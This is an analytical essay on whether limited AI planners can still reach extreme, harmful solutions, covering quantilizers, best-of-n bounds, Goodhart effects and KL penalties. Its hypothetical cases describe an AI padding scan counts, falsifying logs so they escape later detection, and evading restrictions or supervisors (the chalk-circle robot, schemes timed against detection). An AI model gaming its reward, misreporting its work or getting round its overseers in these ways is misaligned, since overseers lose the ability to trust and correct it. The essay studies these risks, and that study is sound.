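If $\delta_0$ is the width of an atom, about $10^{-10}$ metres, then after 12 bounces the uncertainty exceeds two centimetres, roughly the size of a disc. Measuring the launch a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only four bounces. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues on this basis that some abilities have a limit that no amount of intelligence can raise.

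The implications for AI risk depend on how close people already are to the ceiling on performance. The research group AI Impacts explains that a far more intelligent opponent might not have much of an advantage if people with AI tools are near that ceiling on many skills, but that people would be at a serious disadvantage if they are far below it on many important skills.

Good pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and aim again instead of predicting 12 bounces. A commenter on Heninger's post *You can't predict a game of pinball* made the general point that the better an agent can control outcomes, the less it needs accurate long-range forecasts. Another commenter, on the forum version of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, expected a capable planner to make plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts that chaos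 limits what a superintelligence could do, but denies that these limits would stop it from outsmarting humanity.

These replies work against the claim that chaos makes planning useless, but Barak and Edelman make a narrower claim. They doubt the value of elaborate strategies, which they call "three-dimensional chess". They compare two ways for a company to use AI. An AI adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and managers could then check whether the share rises. An AI chief executive would instead follow a strategy that nobody could check along the way, as when a chess program sacrifices its queen and the only explanation is an enormous tree of moves and responses. In business, the responses come from customers and rivals whom nobody can predict that well, so Barak and Edelman see little evidence that such strategies would work.

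Barak and Edelman also cite scores from Swedish army entrance tests. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average, and doctors about 1.2, although the executives earned three times as much as the doctors. If the ability to process information were the key to long-range decisions, they would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%.

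The alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered this the weakest point in the essay, and Edelman agreed that it might be. Companies choose their leaders for charisma, experience and connections as well as intelligence. People who are outstanding in every respect are very rare, so the average intelligence of executives would be moderate even if more intelligence always helped. The scores are also not evidence about abilities far outside the human range. One commenter estimated that an AI running Amazon could take in about 30 million times as much information per day as a human chief executive can read, and thought at least some of it would probably improve the company's decisions. A human executive might get the same benefit from AI advisers, but perhaps only by leaving nearly all the decisions to them.

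Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, objected to the use of chaos theory itself. The relevant results concern systems that stay within fixed bounds and settle into a stable long-run pattern, as the weather varies around a fairly steady climate. Wealth and technology have instead grown for centuries, and their physical limits are still far off. An agent that cannot predict which companies will exist in 20 years might therefore still have good reason to accumulate money, computers and knowledge.

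Barak answered that we can divide the future into a predictable part and noise. A fairly simple rule captures most of the predictable part, and people can use simple rules too. Complicated rules are more sensitive to noise, so they lose their advantage in the long run. Barak mentioned theorems of this kind about Boolean functions, which take a string of zeros and ones and return a zero or a one. Kosoy was not persuaded that they apply here. Kosoy argued that the state a fast process settles into acts as a control on slower ones, so a planner could start with the slow processes it wants to influence and work backwards to what it should do now.

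Barak's answer is plausible as a claim about forecasting. But although "gather resources" is a simple rule, an agent that follows it still has to earn money, write software and win contracts. These are mostly short tasks, where Barak and Edelman expect AI to excel. Another commenter similarly objected that an AI with no advantage in long, complex plans will choose short, simple ones where it does have an advantage, such as breaking into as many computers as possible and copying itself onto them. The AI may also need only a small lead, just as an army might win a battle because it can predict the weather one day further ahead than its enemy.

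Edelman replied to a similar objection by asking why an AI would be more likely to succeed this way than an ambitious group of people with AI tools. Both would face the same defences, including deterrence and cooperation among everyone else. Barak similarly expected attackers and defenders in computer security to benefit from the same tools. Christiano doubted that defenders could rely on their AI tools, because the AI systems that guard a network may join the attack if they have the same flaws as the ones attacking it. The argument from chaos therefore gives some reason to expect a roughly even contest, provided that people can trust their own AI systems, which chaos theory does not help to establish.

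The essay also gives a reason to expect AI systems not to seek extreme scores over long periods. Suppose a system gets a reward only after 50 steps, and each step has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end. It will reach the reward in only about 0.5% of attempts, so it has little to learn from. Barak and Edelman therefore expect developers to train powerful systems on short tasks. Their example is GPT-3, a language model that learned to predict the next word of human writing. A model that maximised the total score on its own output could write "blah" over and over, because after the first few, each "blah" would be almost certain to be a correct prediction. GPT-3 does not do this, because its training never rewarded it for making its own future output predictable. The example is less reassuring now that developers also train language models by reinforcement learning on entire tasks.

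Christiano described how a longer-term aim could emerge even from training on short tasks. Suppose a company trains an AI to write software, rewarding it for how well the software performs in the first hour, and the AI learns to falsify the logs. Weeks later the company notices, labels these cases as failures and trains the AI on them. The AI may learn not to falsify logs, or it may learn to falsify them only in ways that people won't discover later. In the second case, the training has given it an aim that depends on events weeks away. Christiano gave a 40% chance, which he called a wild guess, of significant trouble with this kind of tampering if developers kept using roughly the methods of 2022.

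### Whether agents look for flaws in their own evaluator

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, questioned a different part of the usual story about extreme solutions in a series of posts in 2022, one of them written with Garrett Baker. In that story, an agent has an evaluator that rates plans, and it searches all possible plans for the one with the highest rating. Every rating contains some error, and the more plans the agent compares, the more likely it is that the winning plan is rated highest because of a large error. Turner thought it about 95% likely that developers would never train an evaluator able to withstand a search by an agent of similar intelligence, even for a goal as simple as making diamonds.

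Turner illustrates the problem with a mother who wants her son to take school seriously. She can make him care about working hard, or about plans that she would rate as hard work. At first, both versions of the boy study. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher and unknowingly gives higher ratings to plans that involve him, so the boy who cares about ratings starts spending time near the gym. If he became much more intelligent, he might discover that some pattern of scribbles on a blackboard would raise her rating from 8 to 10,000,000, whereas the boy who cares about hard work has no reason to look for such a pattern.

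According to Turner, realistic agents are more like the boy who cares about hard work. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with a brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is not searching every possible day for the one that most strongly triggers the feeling "this sounds fun". Turner also describes how the boy might form a plan without such a search. He arrives at school and finds his friends talking about a video game. He predicts that the conversation will make him daydream about the game in mathematics, so he walks off to ask someone about problem 3 of the homework. He has dealt with one threat to something he cares about without ranking every possible morning.

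Turner's follow-up, *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading*, adds that values steer an agent's search and are not the thing it tries to maximise. An agent that values learning and can think about its own thinking will avoid ideas that would fool it, because being fooled would mean learning less.

Limits on computing power support Turner's position. An agent that searches all plans for the highest rating must also spend effort defending its evaluator against the misleading plans its search finds. Some critics feared that such agents would still outcompete all others, but Turner thought they would waste too much computation.

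A commenter on one of the posts objected that the same difficulty returns in another form. The mother might fail to instil exactly the value she wanted and get a son who values challenges that require hard work. He would enrol in harder and harder courses and get worse and worse grades, without trying to fool anyone. An agent that values diamonds could have a similar problem. It runs so many factories that saving 0.001% is worth a great deal, and it thinks of a process that uses less energy but leaves some impurities. It must decide how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond. Its search for savings will keep producing cases that test its idea of a diamond, even though it isn't looking for errors in that idea.

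Turner replied that values need not be perfect. A person with a strange urge triggered only by seeing one particular QR code would probably live much the same life as anyone else. Turner conceded that an agent with good values can make terrible mistakes. For example, a boy with good values might read some popular neuroscience and ask a friend to operate on his brain to make him more hard-working. Turner still thinks it matters whether an agent makes such mistakes by accident or seeks them out.

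Whether an agent seeks out errors does matter, because one that does will find many more of them. It is less clear whether developers can build a capable agent that doesn't. A commenter on *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust?* could not think of any reinforcement learning design that might scale to general intelligence and would not search for inputs that exploit errors in its value function. That is only one person's failure to think of an example, but Turner's account of the boy at school was also only speculation about how such a mind might work.

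Even if Turner is right, limited planners may not behave in ordinary ways. Turner allows that the boy who cares about hard work might transform the world if he became superintelligent. And if training has taught the delivery robot to care about scans, then scanning one parcel 150 times gives the robot exactly what it values without fooling its evaluator, even though its designers wanted something else.

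### Small steps from a sensible start

A planner may stay close to ordinary behaviour because of the way it searches. In local search, a planner starts with one plan, tries small changes, keeps those that raise the score and stops when no small change helps. If it starts from a sensible plan, its designers need a proxy that is accurate only along the path it takes, which is often short, whereas a search for the best plan overall requires a proxy that is accurate everywhere.

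Suppose the delivery robot starts with the couriers' usual round, which has 12 stops and uses all 200 moves. Each small change can swap two stops, take a different corridor or replace one stop with another use of the same moves. The scanner rejects any parcel it has already scanned. The robot might find a slightly shorter round, fit in a thirteenth parcel and then stop searching. A computer ten thousand times faster would reach the same round sooner. So the local-search argument is right on one important point, that more computing power does not by itself take such a planner further from its starting plan.

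Now suppose that the scanner's supplier updates the software so that couriers can scan a parcel again if the first attempt fails. Loading the parcels and reaching the nearest door takes the robot 50 moves, and each scan takes one move. The other 11 stops use the remaining 149 moves, an average of about 13.5 each. If the robot drops one of these stops, it loses one scan but can use the saved moves to rescan the first parcel, which raises the score by about 12.5 on average. Dropping each of the other stops raises the score in the same way. After 11 small changes, the robot stands at the nearest door and scans one parcel 150 times.

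The robot needed no extra computing power to reach the extreme solution. Even if it tries 80 changes at every stage, it examines fewer than a thousand plans. After the update, a series of small changes leads from the usual round to the extreme solution, and each change raises the plan's score. The first change also looks fairly innocent, because the robot still makes 11 deliveries and a supervisor might blame the extra scans on a faulty scanner.

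Designers could limit the total distance from the starting plan as well as the size of each step. If the robot had to keep at least ten of its usual stops, it would deliver ten parcels and record about 37 scans. The scan count would be dishonest, but the result would not be a disaster. This limit works because stops are easy to count. For an AI system that can write software and send messages, nobody has a reliable measure of how far a plan is from ordinary ones, and a small change to a plan may have very large effects. For example, the robot could keep 11 of its 12 stops and use the time saved to message the supplier, asking to be credited with a million scans.

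## How far a limited search can move towards the extreme

The delivery robot reached an extreme solution in 11 small changes because each change raised its score. Reaching one is much harder for a planner that draws complete plans at random and compares them. There is a simple mathematical limit on how far such a planner can move towards the extreme, however badly the designers chose the proxy. The limit no longer holds once the planner can judge unfinished plans.

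### Bits of optimisation pressure

Suppose that the robot's software proposes plans much like the couriers' usual rounds, with an occasional oddity. Its base distribution is the spread of plans it would produce without any selection for the proxy. If a share $s$ of that distribution scores at least as well as the plan the robot finally chooses, the search has applied

$$\log_2\frac1s$$

bits of optimisation pressure. Reaching the top half takes one bit, the top quarter two bits, and the top thousandth about ten.

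The simplest search draws $n$ plans independently, scores them all and keeps the best. The winner typically comes from about the top $1/n$ of the base distribution, so the search applies about $\log_2 n$ bits, and each further bit doubles the work. If a person spends ten minutes judging each plan, 10 bits take a week of non-stop work and 20 bits take about 20 years.

### The best of n samples

The robot could still raise its score enormously by messaging the scanner's supplier and asking to be credited with a million scans. Suppose that its software proposes this once in a billion plans. The robot can choose the message only if it turns up among the $n$ plans drawn. If each draw produces it with probability $p$, then

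$$\Pr(\text{the robot sends the message})\ \le\ 1-(1-p)^n\ \le\ np$$

Picking the best of $n$ therefore makes any plan at most $n$ times as likely as it was under the base distribution. With $p=10^{-9}$ and $n=1{,}000$, the robot sends the message with probability at most $10^{-6}$. The same bound applies to any group of plans, such as all the harmful ones together. It also holds for any proxy, even one that an enemy designed, because it doesn't depend on the scores.

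Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability of each plan. Let $F(y)$ be the share of the base distribution that scores no higher than plan $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the share that scores strictly lower. If no two plans have the same score, the planner chooses $y$ with probability

$$F(y)^n-F^-(y)^n$$

For the highest-scoring plan this equals $1-(1-p)^n$, which is almost exactly $np$ when $np$ is small. So no general bound can be much tighter.

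The bound is less reassuring when harmful proposals are more common in the base distribution. If one proposal in a thousand is harmful and the proxy ranks the harmful ones highest, the best of 1,000 is harmful 63% of the time. Beirami and colleagues note that attackers use best-of-$n$ selection in this way to get forbidden answers out of language models. It is also hard to establish that a harm is as rare as one in a billion. If a million sampled proposals include no harmful ones, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about three in a million are harmful, so the best of 1,000 could still be harmful 0.3% of the time. The bound also applies to each decision separately. Even at a rate of one in a billion, a company with a million robots that each plan once a day might see one such message a day.

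A satisficer that draws plans at random and stops at the first acceptable one obeys a similar rule. If a share $w$ of the base distribution is acceptable, the satisficer needs $1/w$ draws on average, and it makes each acceptable plan exactly $1/w$ times as likely as under the base distribution. It is no milder than a planner that keeps the best of its draws. With $w=1/1000$, the satisficer examines 1,000 plans on average, and its choice outscores a single random draw 99.95% of the time, compared with 99.90% for the best of 1,000. Beirami and colleagues conclude that stopping at a threshold raises the score more effectively for a given amount of computing.

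### Quantilizers

A satisficer of this kind, with its threshold set by rank, is a quantilizer. Jessica Taylor proposed the design in 2015 while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group on AI risk. A $q$-quantilizer ranks the plans in the base distribution by their expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the base distribution might weight actions by how likely a person is to take them.

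A $q$-quantilizer makes no plan more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the base distribution. The expected harm that the proxy leaves out is therefore at most $1/q$ times that of the base distribution. This limit is ten times for a 0.1-quantilizer and 100 times for a 0.01-quantilizer.

Taylor also proved that no other strategy gets a higher score within the same limit on hidden harm. *When to use quantilization* explains that a strategy that makes some plan more than $1/q$ times as likely would exceed the limit if all the hidden harm lay in that plan. A planner that keeps every plan within this factor gets the highest score by making the best plans $1/q$ times as likely and dropping the rest.

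The choice of $q$ still matters. If scores follow a normal distribution, the top 10% of plans average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, the top 1% average 2.67 and the top 0.1% average 3.37. Going from 1% to 0.1% adds 0.7 standard deviations to the score but multiplies the possible hidden harm by ten. Unless ordinary plans have almost no hidden harm, a quantilizer with a fairly large $q$ is the sensible choice.

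Stuart Armstrong worried that a satisficer might turn itself into a maximiser or build one. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will rarely do so if building a maximiser is bizarre under the base distribution. This answer gets weaker as more people build maximisers.

The guarantee is of little use when harm is already common. Suppose couriers pad their scan counts on one day in a hundred, and those days have the highest scores. A 0.01-quantilizer that imitates them may then pad its count every day.

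Quantilizing can also do worse than imitating people when ordinary plans have large hidden benefits as well as large hidden costs. Suppose half of all ordinary plans do 1,000 units of unseen good and the other half do 1,000 units of unseen harm. Imitating people then has an average hidden effect of zero. But if the harmful plans score slightly higher on the proxy, a 0.5-quantilizer picks only those and does 1,000 units of harm every time. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proved that when hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only pure imitation has any guarantee. Quantilizing gives the best guarantee only when there is a limit to how far a plan's true value can exceed its score.

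Repeated decisions weaken the bound quickly. A robot that applies a 0.1-quantilizer afresh on each of ten days can make a particular sequence of ten plans $10^{10}$ times as likely as it is under the base distribution. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the design to Markov decision processes and gives a polynomial-time algorithm, but assumes that the harm from each decision is independent of the others. This assumption is reasonable for damaged parcels, but it fails if the robot leaves one empty crate by the fire exit each day and the tenth crate blocks the door.

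Carey also tested quantilizers on three small control problems with flawed proxies. In one, the proxy rewarded a simulated one-legged robot for leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximise it leaned until it fell over. In another, a pinball agent trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely. Quantilizers that learned from the best-scoring human attempts achieved more of the true objective than the maximisers in all three problems. But a quantilizer clearly beat an agent that imitated all the human attempts only on the robot problem, and the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator on the other two. The tests are therefore better evidence that quantilizing avoids the worst exploits than that it improves on ordinary behaviour.

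### Searching in stages

All these limits assume that the planner judges only finished plans. Suppose instead that the robot divides its day into ten stages, that the stages don't affect one another, and that it can score each one separately. At every stage it draws 1,000 continuations and keeps the best. After 10,000 evaluations it has a plan that is in about the top thousandth at all ten stages. A plan drawn blindly from the base distribution is that good with probability

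$$\left(\frac1{1000}\right)^{10}=10^{-30}$$

Blind sampling would therefore need about $10^{30}$ tries to match it, which would take about 30 trillion years at a billion plans a second. Matching only the total score would need about $10^{24}$ tries if stage scores follow a normal distribution, which would still take tens of millions of years. The staged search gets about 100 bits from its 10,000 evaluations, compared with about 13 bits if the same number had been used on complete plans.

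By choosing among $n$ continuations at each of $m$ stages, the planner can raise a plan's probability by a factor of up to $n^m$. The robot may almost always choose a harm with a base probability of $10^{-9}$ if the harm consists of ten parts, each of which looks like the best continuation at its stage. Beirami and colleagues likewise note that selecting block by block has the effect of an exponentially larger $n$.

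*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an even simpler case. A program must produce a string of $D$ zeros using a random source that gives 0 or 1 with equal chance. If it can check only complete strings, it needs $2^D D$ random digits on average. If it can also check unfinished strings, it can discard each wrong digit at once and needs only $2D$ on average. For a string of 50 zeros, that reduces the average from about $6\times10^{16}$ random digits to 100.

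Training can have a similar effect. Developers sometimes train a language model on its own best-of-$n$ answers, as Beirami and colleagues report that Llama 2's developers did in 2023. The selected answers then shape a new base distribution. If training reproduced the selected distribution perfectly, a second round would turn $F(y)^n$ into

$$\left(F(y)^n\right)^n=F(y)^{n^2}$$

so two rounds of picking the best of 1,000 would equal one round of picking the best of a million, and ten rounds would equal the best of $10^{30}$. Real training is not perfect, and a model may never learn a rare plan that appears in none of its examples. But a bound that designers calculated for the original model does not carry over to the retrained one.

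### When unfinished plans are hard to judge

A staged search needs scores for partial plans that help predict how the finished plans will turn out. The ideal score is the average result over all the completions the base distribution might produce, with good results counting for more. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) show in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* that a program with these scores can sample good plans efficiently, step by step, even where sampling whole plans would take exponentially longer. They add that computing the ideal scores is typically intractable too.

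For example, a robot might have to choose parcels that together weigh exactly 100 kilograms. It can check a finished selection by adding up the weights. To judge a half-finished selection, it has to know whether some of the remaining parcels add up to exactly the missing weight, which is the same kind of problem. Botta and colleagues use this version of the knapsack problem to prove that producing an acceptable string can be NP-hard even when checking one is easy.

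They also construct a case in which a cleverer search does not help. A text generator picks every digit except the last at random, then allows an acceptable ending only if all the earlier digits match a secret string. A wrong guess reveals only that it is wrong, so the number of tries any program needs grows exponentially with the length of the string.

The same applies to the building that theorists construct from a logical formula. If the robot could quickly check whether its first few button presses still allowed a guaranteed escape, it could solve 3-SAT by fixing one variable at a time. Unless P = NP, no such fast and perfect checker exists. The hardness theorems therefore limit staged search only where good partial scores are unavailable.

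Many proxies, such as scans, sales, clicks and profits, build up during a plan, so a limited search can use them to score partial progress. A scheme that scores nothing until a dozen secret steps have all succeeded is much harder for such a search to find, unless the planner has learned from similar schemes to recognise a promising start.

Imperfect scores are a further obstacle, because small errors can build up over a long plan. Rohatgi and colleagues consider strings of the letters a, b and c in which c is forbidden, and a scorer that overrates every partial string ending in a. If it overrates them by 10%, a program that picks letters one at a time using these scores produces a string of 100 a's about 105 times as often as it should. Scoring errors may therefore pull a planner steadily in one direction rather than keep it near ordinary behaviour.

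A planner can correct much of this error build-up by undoing steps. Rohatgi and colleagues designed a method that sometimes erases its latest step, with a probability that depends on the scores before and after it. The method is therefore likely to remove a step that looked good at first but led to poor scores. They proved that, for a broad class of errors, the results do not get worse as plans get longer. In their experiments, the method also outperformed simpler ones at tasks such as writing test cases for computer programs. It is designed to sample good plans in the right proportions, not to find the highest score, but it shows that error build-up does not dependably limit guided search.

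### What selection does to the true objective

A plan can score far above ordinary ones and still be good. Whether strong selection helps or harms the designers depends on the errors in the proxy. Suppose that each plan has a true value $V$ and that the proxy reports

$$U=V+X$$

where $X$ is an error independent of $V$. If both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, each contributes half of a high score on average. The best of 1,000 plans has an expected score of 4.58 and an expected true value of 2.29. The best of a million has an expected true value of 3.44. The designers are always disappointed, since they get only half of what the proxy promised, but more selection still gives them better plans.

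If the error instead exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^3$ for every $x$ above 1, its standard deviation is only 0.87, so this proxy is more accurate than the other by the usual measure.

| Error in the proxy | Expected true value, best of 1,000 | Expected true value, best of a million |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 2.29 | 3.44 |
| $1/x^3$ tail, standard deviation 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.04 |

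A random plan has an expected true value of 0, so the million-fold search has gained almost nothing. If errors are normal, a plan that scores 20 is about $10^{43}$ times as likely to have a value of 10 and an error of 10 as a value of 0 and an error of 20. With the other kind of error, an error above 20 has a probability of one in 8,000, while a value above 10 has a probability of about $10^{-23}$, so nearly every plan that scores 20 is an ordinary plan with a very large error.

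The effect of demanding a higher proxy score depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $x$ eventually falls more slowly than every exponential function $e^{-tx}$ with $t>0$. Otherwise it is light-tailed. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied how the expected true value changes as a planner demands higher and higher proxy scores. If the error is independent of the true value and sufficiently heavy-tailed, and the true value has a much lighter tail, the expected true value returns to that of the base distribution. If the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper limit, it grows without limit.

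Kwa and colleagues call the first outcome catastrophic Goodhart. The name overstates the result, because the designers end up no worse off than if they had not optimised at all. In a real catastrophe, the plans with huge errors would also do damage, and a model with independent errors leaves out that possibility. Kwa and colleagues point out that their model, in which the agent picks at random among plans above a threshold, could describe a satisficer. A satisficer with a demanding threshold therefore faces the same problem as a maximiser.

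Light tails are not enough if the error depends on the true value. In a counterexample from the paper, the true value is normal, and the proxy is exactly right for plans with a value below −1 or above 1. For the mediocre plans in between, it adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre plans with lucky errors, so the true value stays at or below 1 however strong the selection. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but it is 1, because even among mediocre plans selection favours the better ones.)

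### Penalties for leaving the base distribution

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a language model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. Developers then train the language model to earn high predicted ratings. Because the reward model makes mistakes, they commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from the original language model. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a new policy $\pi$ and a base policy $\pi_0$ is

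$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\log_2\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

in bits. It averages, over the plans that the new policy chooses, the logarithm of how many times as likely each plan has become. For the best of 1,000 samples, a formula from Beirami and colleagues puts it at no more than about 8.5 bits.

Because the KL divergence is an average, a policy can keep it small while occasionally doing something extreme. For example, the robot could follow its ordinary routine but send the message asking for a million scans on one day in 10,000. This would raise its average score by 100 scans a day. The message would be 100,000 times as likely as under the base distribution, but the divergence would be only about 0.0015 bits. Picking the best of 1,000 may have a divergence thousands of times as large, but it can't raise the probability of the message above $10^{-6}$, at which the message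 adds one scan a day to the average score.

With a heavy-tailed proxy, a policy can always get the same average gain with less divergence by aiming for higher scores more rarely. If the robot's software would ask for a billion scans with probability $10^{-12}$, the robot could send that message once in ten million days. It would gain the same 100 scans a day with about a thousandth of the divergence. Kwa and colleagues proved that whenever the base policy's proxy scores are heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small divergence. Such a small divergence can hardly raise true value at all if true value is light-tailed. With light-tailed proxy scores, by contrast, a policy close to the base can raise its average score only a little. Raising the mean of a normal distribution by 15 standard deviations takes at least 162 bits.

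The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. A weak penalty may also allow so much divergence that the true value rises along with the error. Kwa and colleagues worry more about developers who hold the divergence near a fixed target, as some do. They describe an AI system that can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it cheats, and how much it gains each time it cheats. Under a fixed limit on divergence, it gains most by cheating on a larger scale, and it can lower the quality of its answers to make that possible.

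Another kind of penalty works even less well. Suppose the robot subtracts a penalty for rarity from each plan's score and always picks the plan with the highest total. An ordinary plan with a base probability of one in 1,000 is a million times as likely as the message, a difference of about 20 bits. Unless the penalty is more than about 50,000 scans per bit, the robot sends the message every day. *When to use quantilization* warns that an agent maximising such a mixed score tends to settle on one fixed action, and nothing limits the hidden harm in that action. A quantilizer avoids this because it has to spread its choices over a fraction of the base distribution.

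Kwa and colleagues also tested whether the scores from real reward models have heavy tails. They measured the scores that two open models gave to 30,000 random strings, and the scores that one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave to 16,000 texts from a language model. The results mostly looked light-tailed, though Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. They then used an optimisation method to search for strings that Starling scored very highly. The best one was so improbable under the language model that using it 1% of the time would have added about 19 bits of divergence, for a gain of only 0.026 points. Ordinary selection could have produced a far larger gain with the same divergence.

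That is moderately good news about these two reward models, which are small and now several years old. But the search covered only a tiny part of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible strings, and errors could still depend on quality even if the scores are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues suspect that such dependence explains why other researchers have seen true quality fall under strong optimisation.

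Designers can rule out heavy tails by capping the proxy, for example by counting at most 20 scans a day. A message asking for a million scans would then score only eight more than an ordinary day. But the cap can introduce its own error when the true objective has heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so an agent with clipped rewards would get the same reward whether its owners lost slightly more than the cap in a day or everything they had.

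## The argument that approximate optimisation is still dangerous

The argument that limited planners are dangerous has three premises. First, a harmful plan only needs to score high enough on the proxy. Second, finding such a plan may take less work than doing the job honestly. Third, to carry out the plan, the agent only has to outwit the people and machines that would stop it. Each premise holds in some cases and fails in others.

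### How high a harmful plan has to score

The delivery robot that can rescan parcels could do harm even if its plan is far from optimal. If its search stops after five small changes, it records about 75 scans, half the maximum of 150, and drops five of its 12 deliveries. Each change that raises the score also drops a delivery, so even a mediocre optimiser does some harm.

In other cases the harm begins only near the optimum. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, examines a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in which the true objective depends on several features of the world and the proxy counts only some of them. In Neth's example, people care about the sum of happiness $x$ and beauty $y$. Neither can fall below zero, and limited resources impose the constraint

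$$2^x+2^y\le 20$$

Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is happiness alone. Suppose the world starts with 3 units of each, a total of 6. The optimiser first uses up spare resources, which raises happiness to about 3.6 without any loss of beauty and brings the total to 6.6. After that, it has to sacrifice beauty to raise happiness further. The total falls back to 6 when happiness reaches 4, which is 94% of the highest possible proxy score, and to 4.25 when the proxy reaches its maximum. A planner that reached only 90% of the maximum would improve this world, as long as it gave up no more beauty than necessary.

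In this model, full maximisation reduces every feature the proxy omits to its minimum, because any remaining amount could be traded for more of what the proxy counts. Neth shows that the result is worse than the starting point if the world already has some of an omitted feature and losing all of it would outweigh any possible gain. This condition seems plausible for many things people care about, but it does not always hold. If the world starts with 2 units each of happiness and beauty, even full maximisation raises the total from 4 to 4.25. Neth also points out that the results concern the long run and do not establish how soon things get worse.

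So the first premise is right that a plan can cause harm without being optimal. But how close to optimal a plan can safely be depends on the trade-off between the proxy and the true objective, which designers may not know.

### When cheating is the easier problem

A print shop has 40 jobs for one machine. Each job has a deadline, and the time needed to clean the machine between two jobs depends on which jobs they are and which comes first. The jobs can go in about $8\times10^{47}$ orders. Deciding whether any order meets every deadline is NP-complete, because the travelling salesman problem is a special case. A computer that tested a billion orders a second would need more than $10^{31}$ years to try them all.

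The shop's software rejects a proposed schedule if any job on it is late. The programmer forgot to require that all 40 jobs appear. An empty schedule contains no late jobs, so it passes, and a planner can produce it in one step.

The number of orders exaggerates how hard the honest task is. A standard method that finds the quickest way to complete each subset of the jobs needs about $4\times10^{14}$ steps, or five days at a billion steps a second, and good scheduling software is often much faster. The danger depends on how easily a particular planner finds an honest schedule compared with a cheat. Suppose a satisficer proposes schedules at random and accepts the first one that passes, and one proposal in a million is empty.

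| Share of complete schedules that meet every deadline | Chance that the accepted schedule is empty | Average number of proposals |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| One in a million | 50% | 500,000 |
| One in a billion | 99.9% | 1,000,000 |

As the deadlines get tighter, the planner goes from almost always being honest to almost always cheating, although its goal and method stay the same. Hardness causes the cheating because it stops the planner from finding honest schedules but not from finding the empty one.

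The same table gives a reason to doubt that more capable planners are always more dangerous. A better scheduler might find an honest solution once in a thousand proposals instead of once in a billion. It would then cheat 0.1% of the time, down from 99.9%.

The shop can also repair its checker with one line of code. The planner might then list all 40 jobs and give each a duration of zero, but the shop can forbid that too. After each repair, the easiest remaining cheat is harder to find, and once finding a cheat is harder than doing the work, a limited planner will mostly do the work.

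In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) argue that designers will generally not reach that point. They adapt a 1991 model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which an employee divides limited effort among several aspects of a job and the employer can measure only some of them. They prove that if evaluation influences an AI agent at all, the agent will generally put too little effort into whatever the evaluation leaves out.

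The bias may be mild. Suppose that speed and accuracy matter equally, that only speed is measurable, and that the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it. The best split of effort is even. If the agent gives equal weight to its evaluation and to the true objective, it spends 80% of its effort on speed, which lowers total quality by only 5%. If it gives the evaluation 90% of the weight, it spends 99% of its effort on speed and total quality falls by 23%.

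Wang and Huang expect larger gaps as agents get more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need a separate check. If a fifth of all pairs interact, an agent with 10 tools has at least 19 aspects to check, and an agent with 100 tools has at least 1,090. Designers who can make two checks per tool could cover all 19 aspects of the smaller agent but only 18% of the larger agent's. Wang and Huang prove that the share covered falls towards zero if the number of checks grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools.

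This result assumes that each check covers only one aspect. In practice, a single test of the final product can catch many faults at once, whichever tools caused them. A customer can tell that no printed leaflets arrived without knowing which part of the software failed. The model is a good reason to expect some gaps in any evaluation, but it doesn't show that a planner can easily find them or that they are dangerous.

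### Out-planning the people who would stop it

People soon notice an idle printing machine. A shortcut does lasting harm only if nobody notices it in time or if the agent can resist correction. The argument therefore depends on the third premise, and complexity theory gives little reassurance about it because, as Scott Aaronson remarked, a machine would need only better heuristics than people have.

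Still, supervisors have an advantage, because they can switch an agent off without understanding its plan. Suppose a scheme takes 50 steps and supervisors have a 5% chance of noticing each one. The scheme goes unnoticed about 8% of the time. If the company shuts down every copy of the agent at the first alarm, the odds strongly favour the supervisors. If it just deletes the failed run and starts another, the scheme will take 13 attempts on average to succeed. So the outcome may depend more on how people respond to a warning than on who is the better planner.

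A capable agent might also attack the means of stopping it. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) imagine a powerful robot that has been told to stay inside a chalk circle. The robot could persuade a person to act for it, or build a helper from some of its own parts and send that out. It could damage its cameras so that it no longer sees the circle, or find a way out that its designers never thought of. None of these plans has to be optimal. The example only illustrates how restrictions can fail, and Kovarik and colleagues take no position on whether a real agent would get around them.

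It also assumes that the robot has a reason to leave the circle. Many people who worry about AI think that most goals would give it one.

### Whether limited agents would seek power

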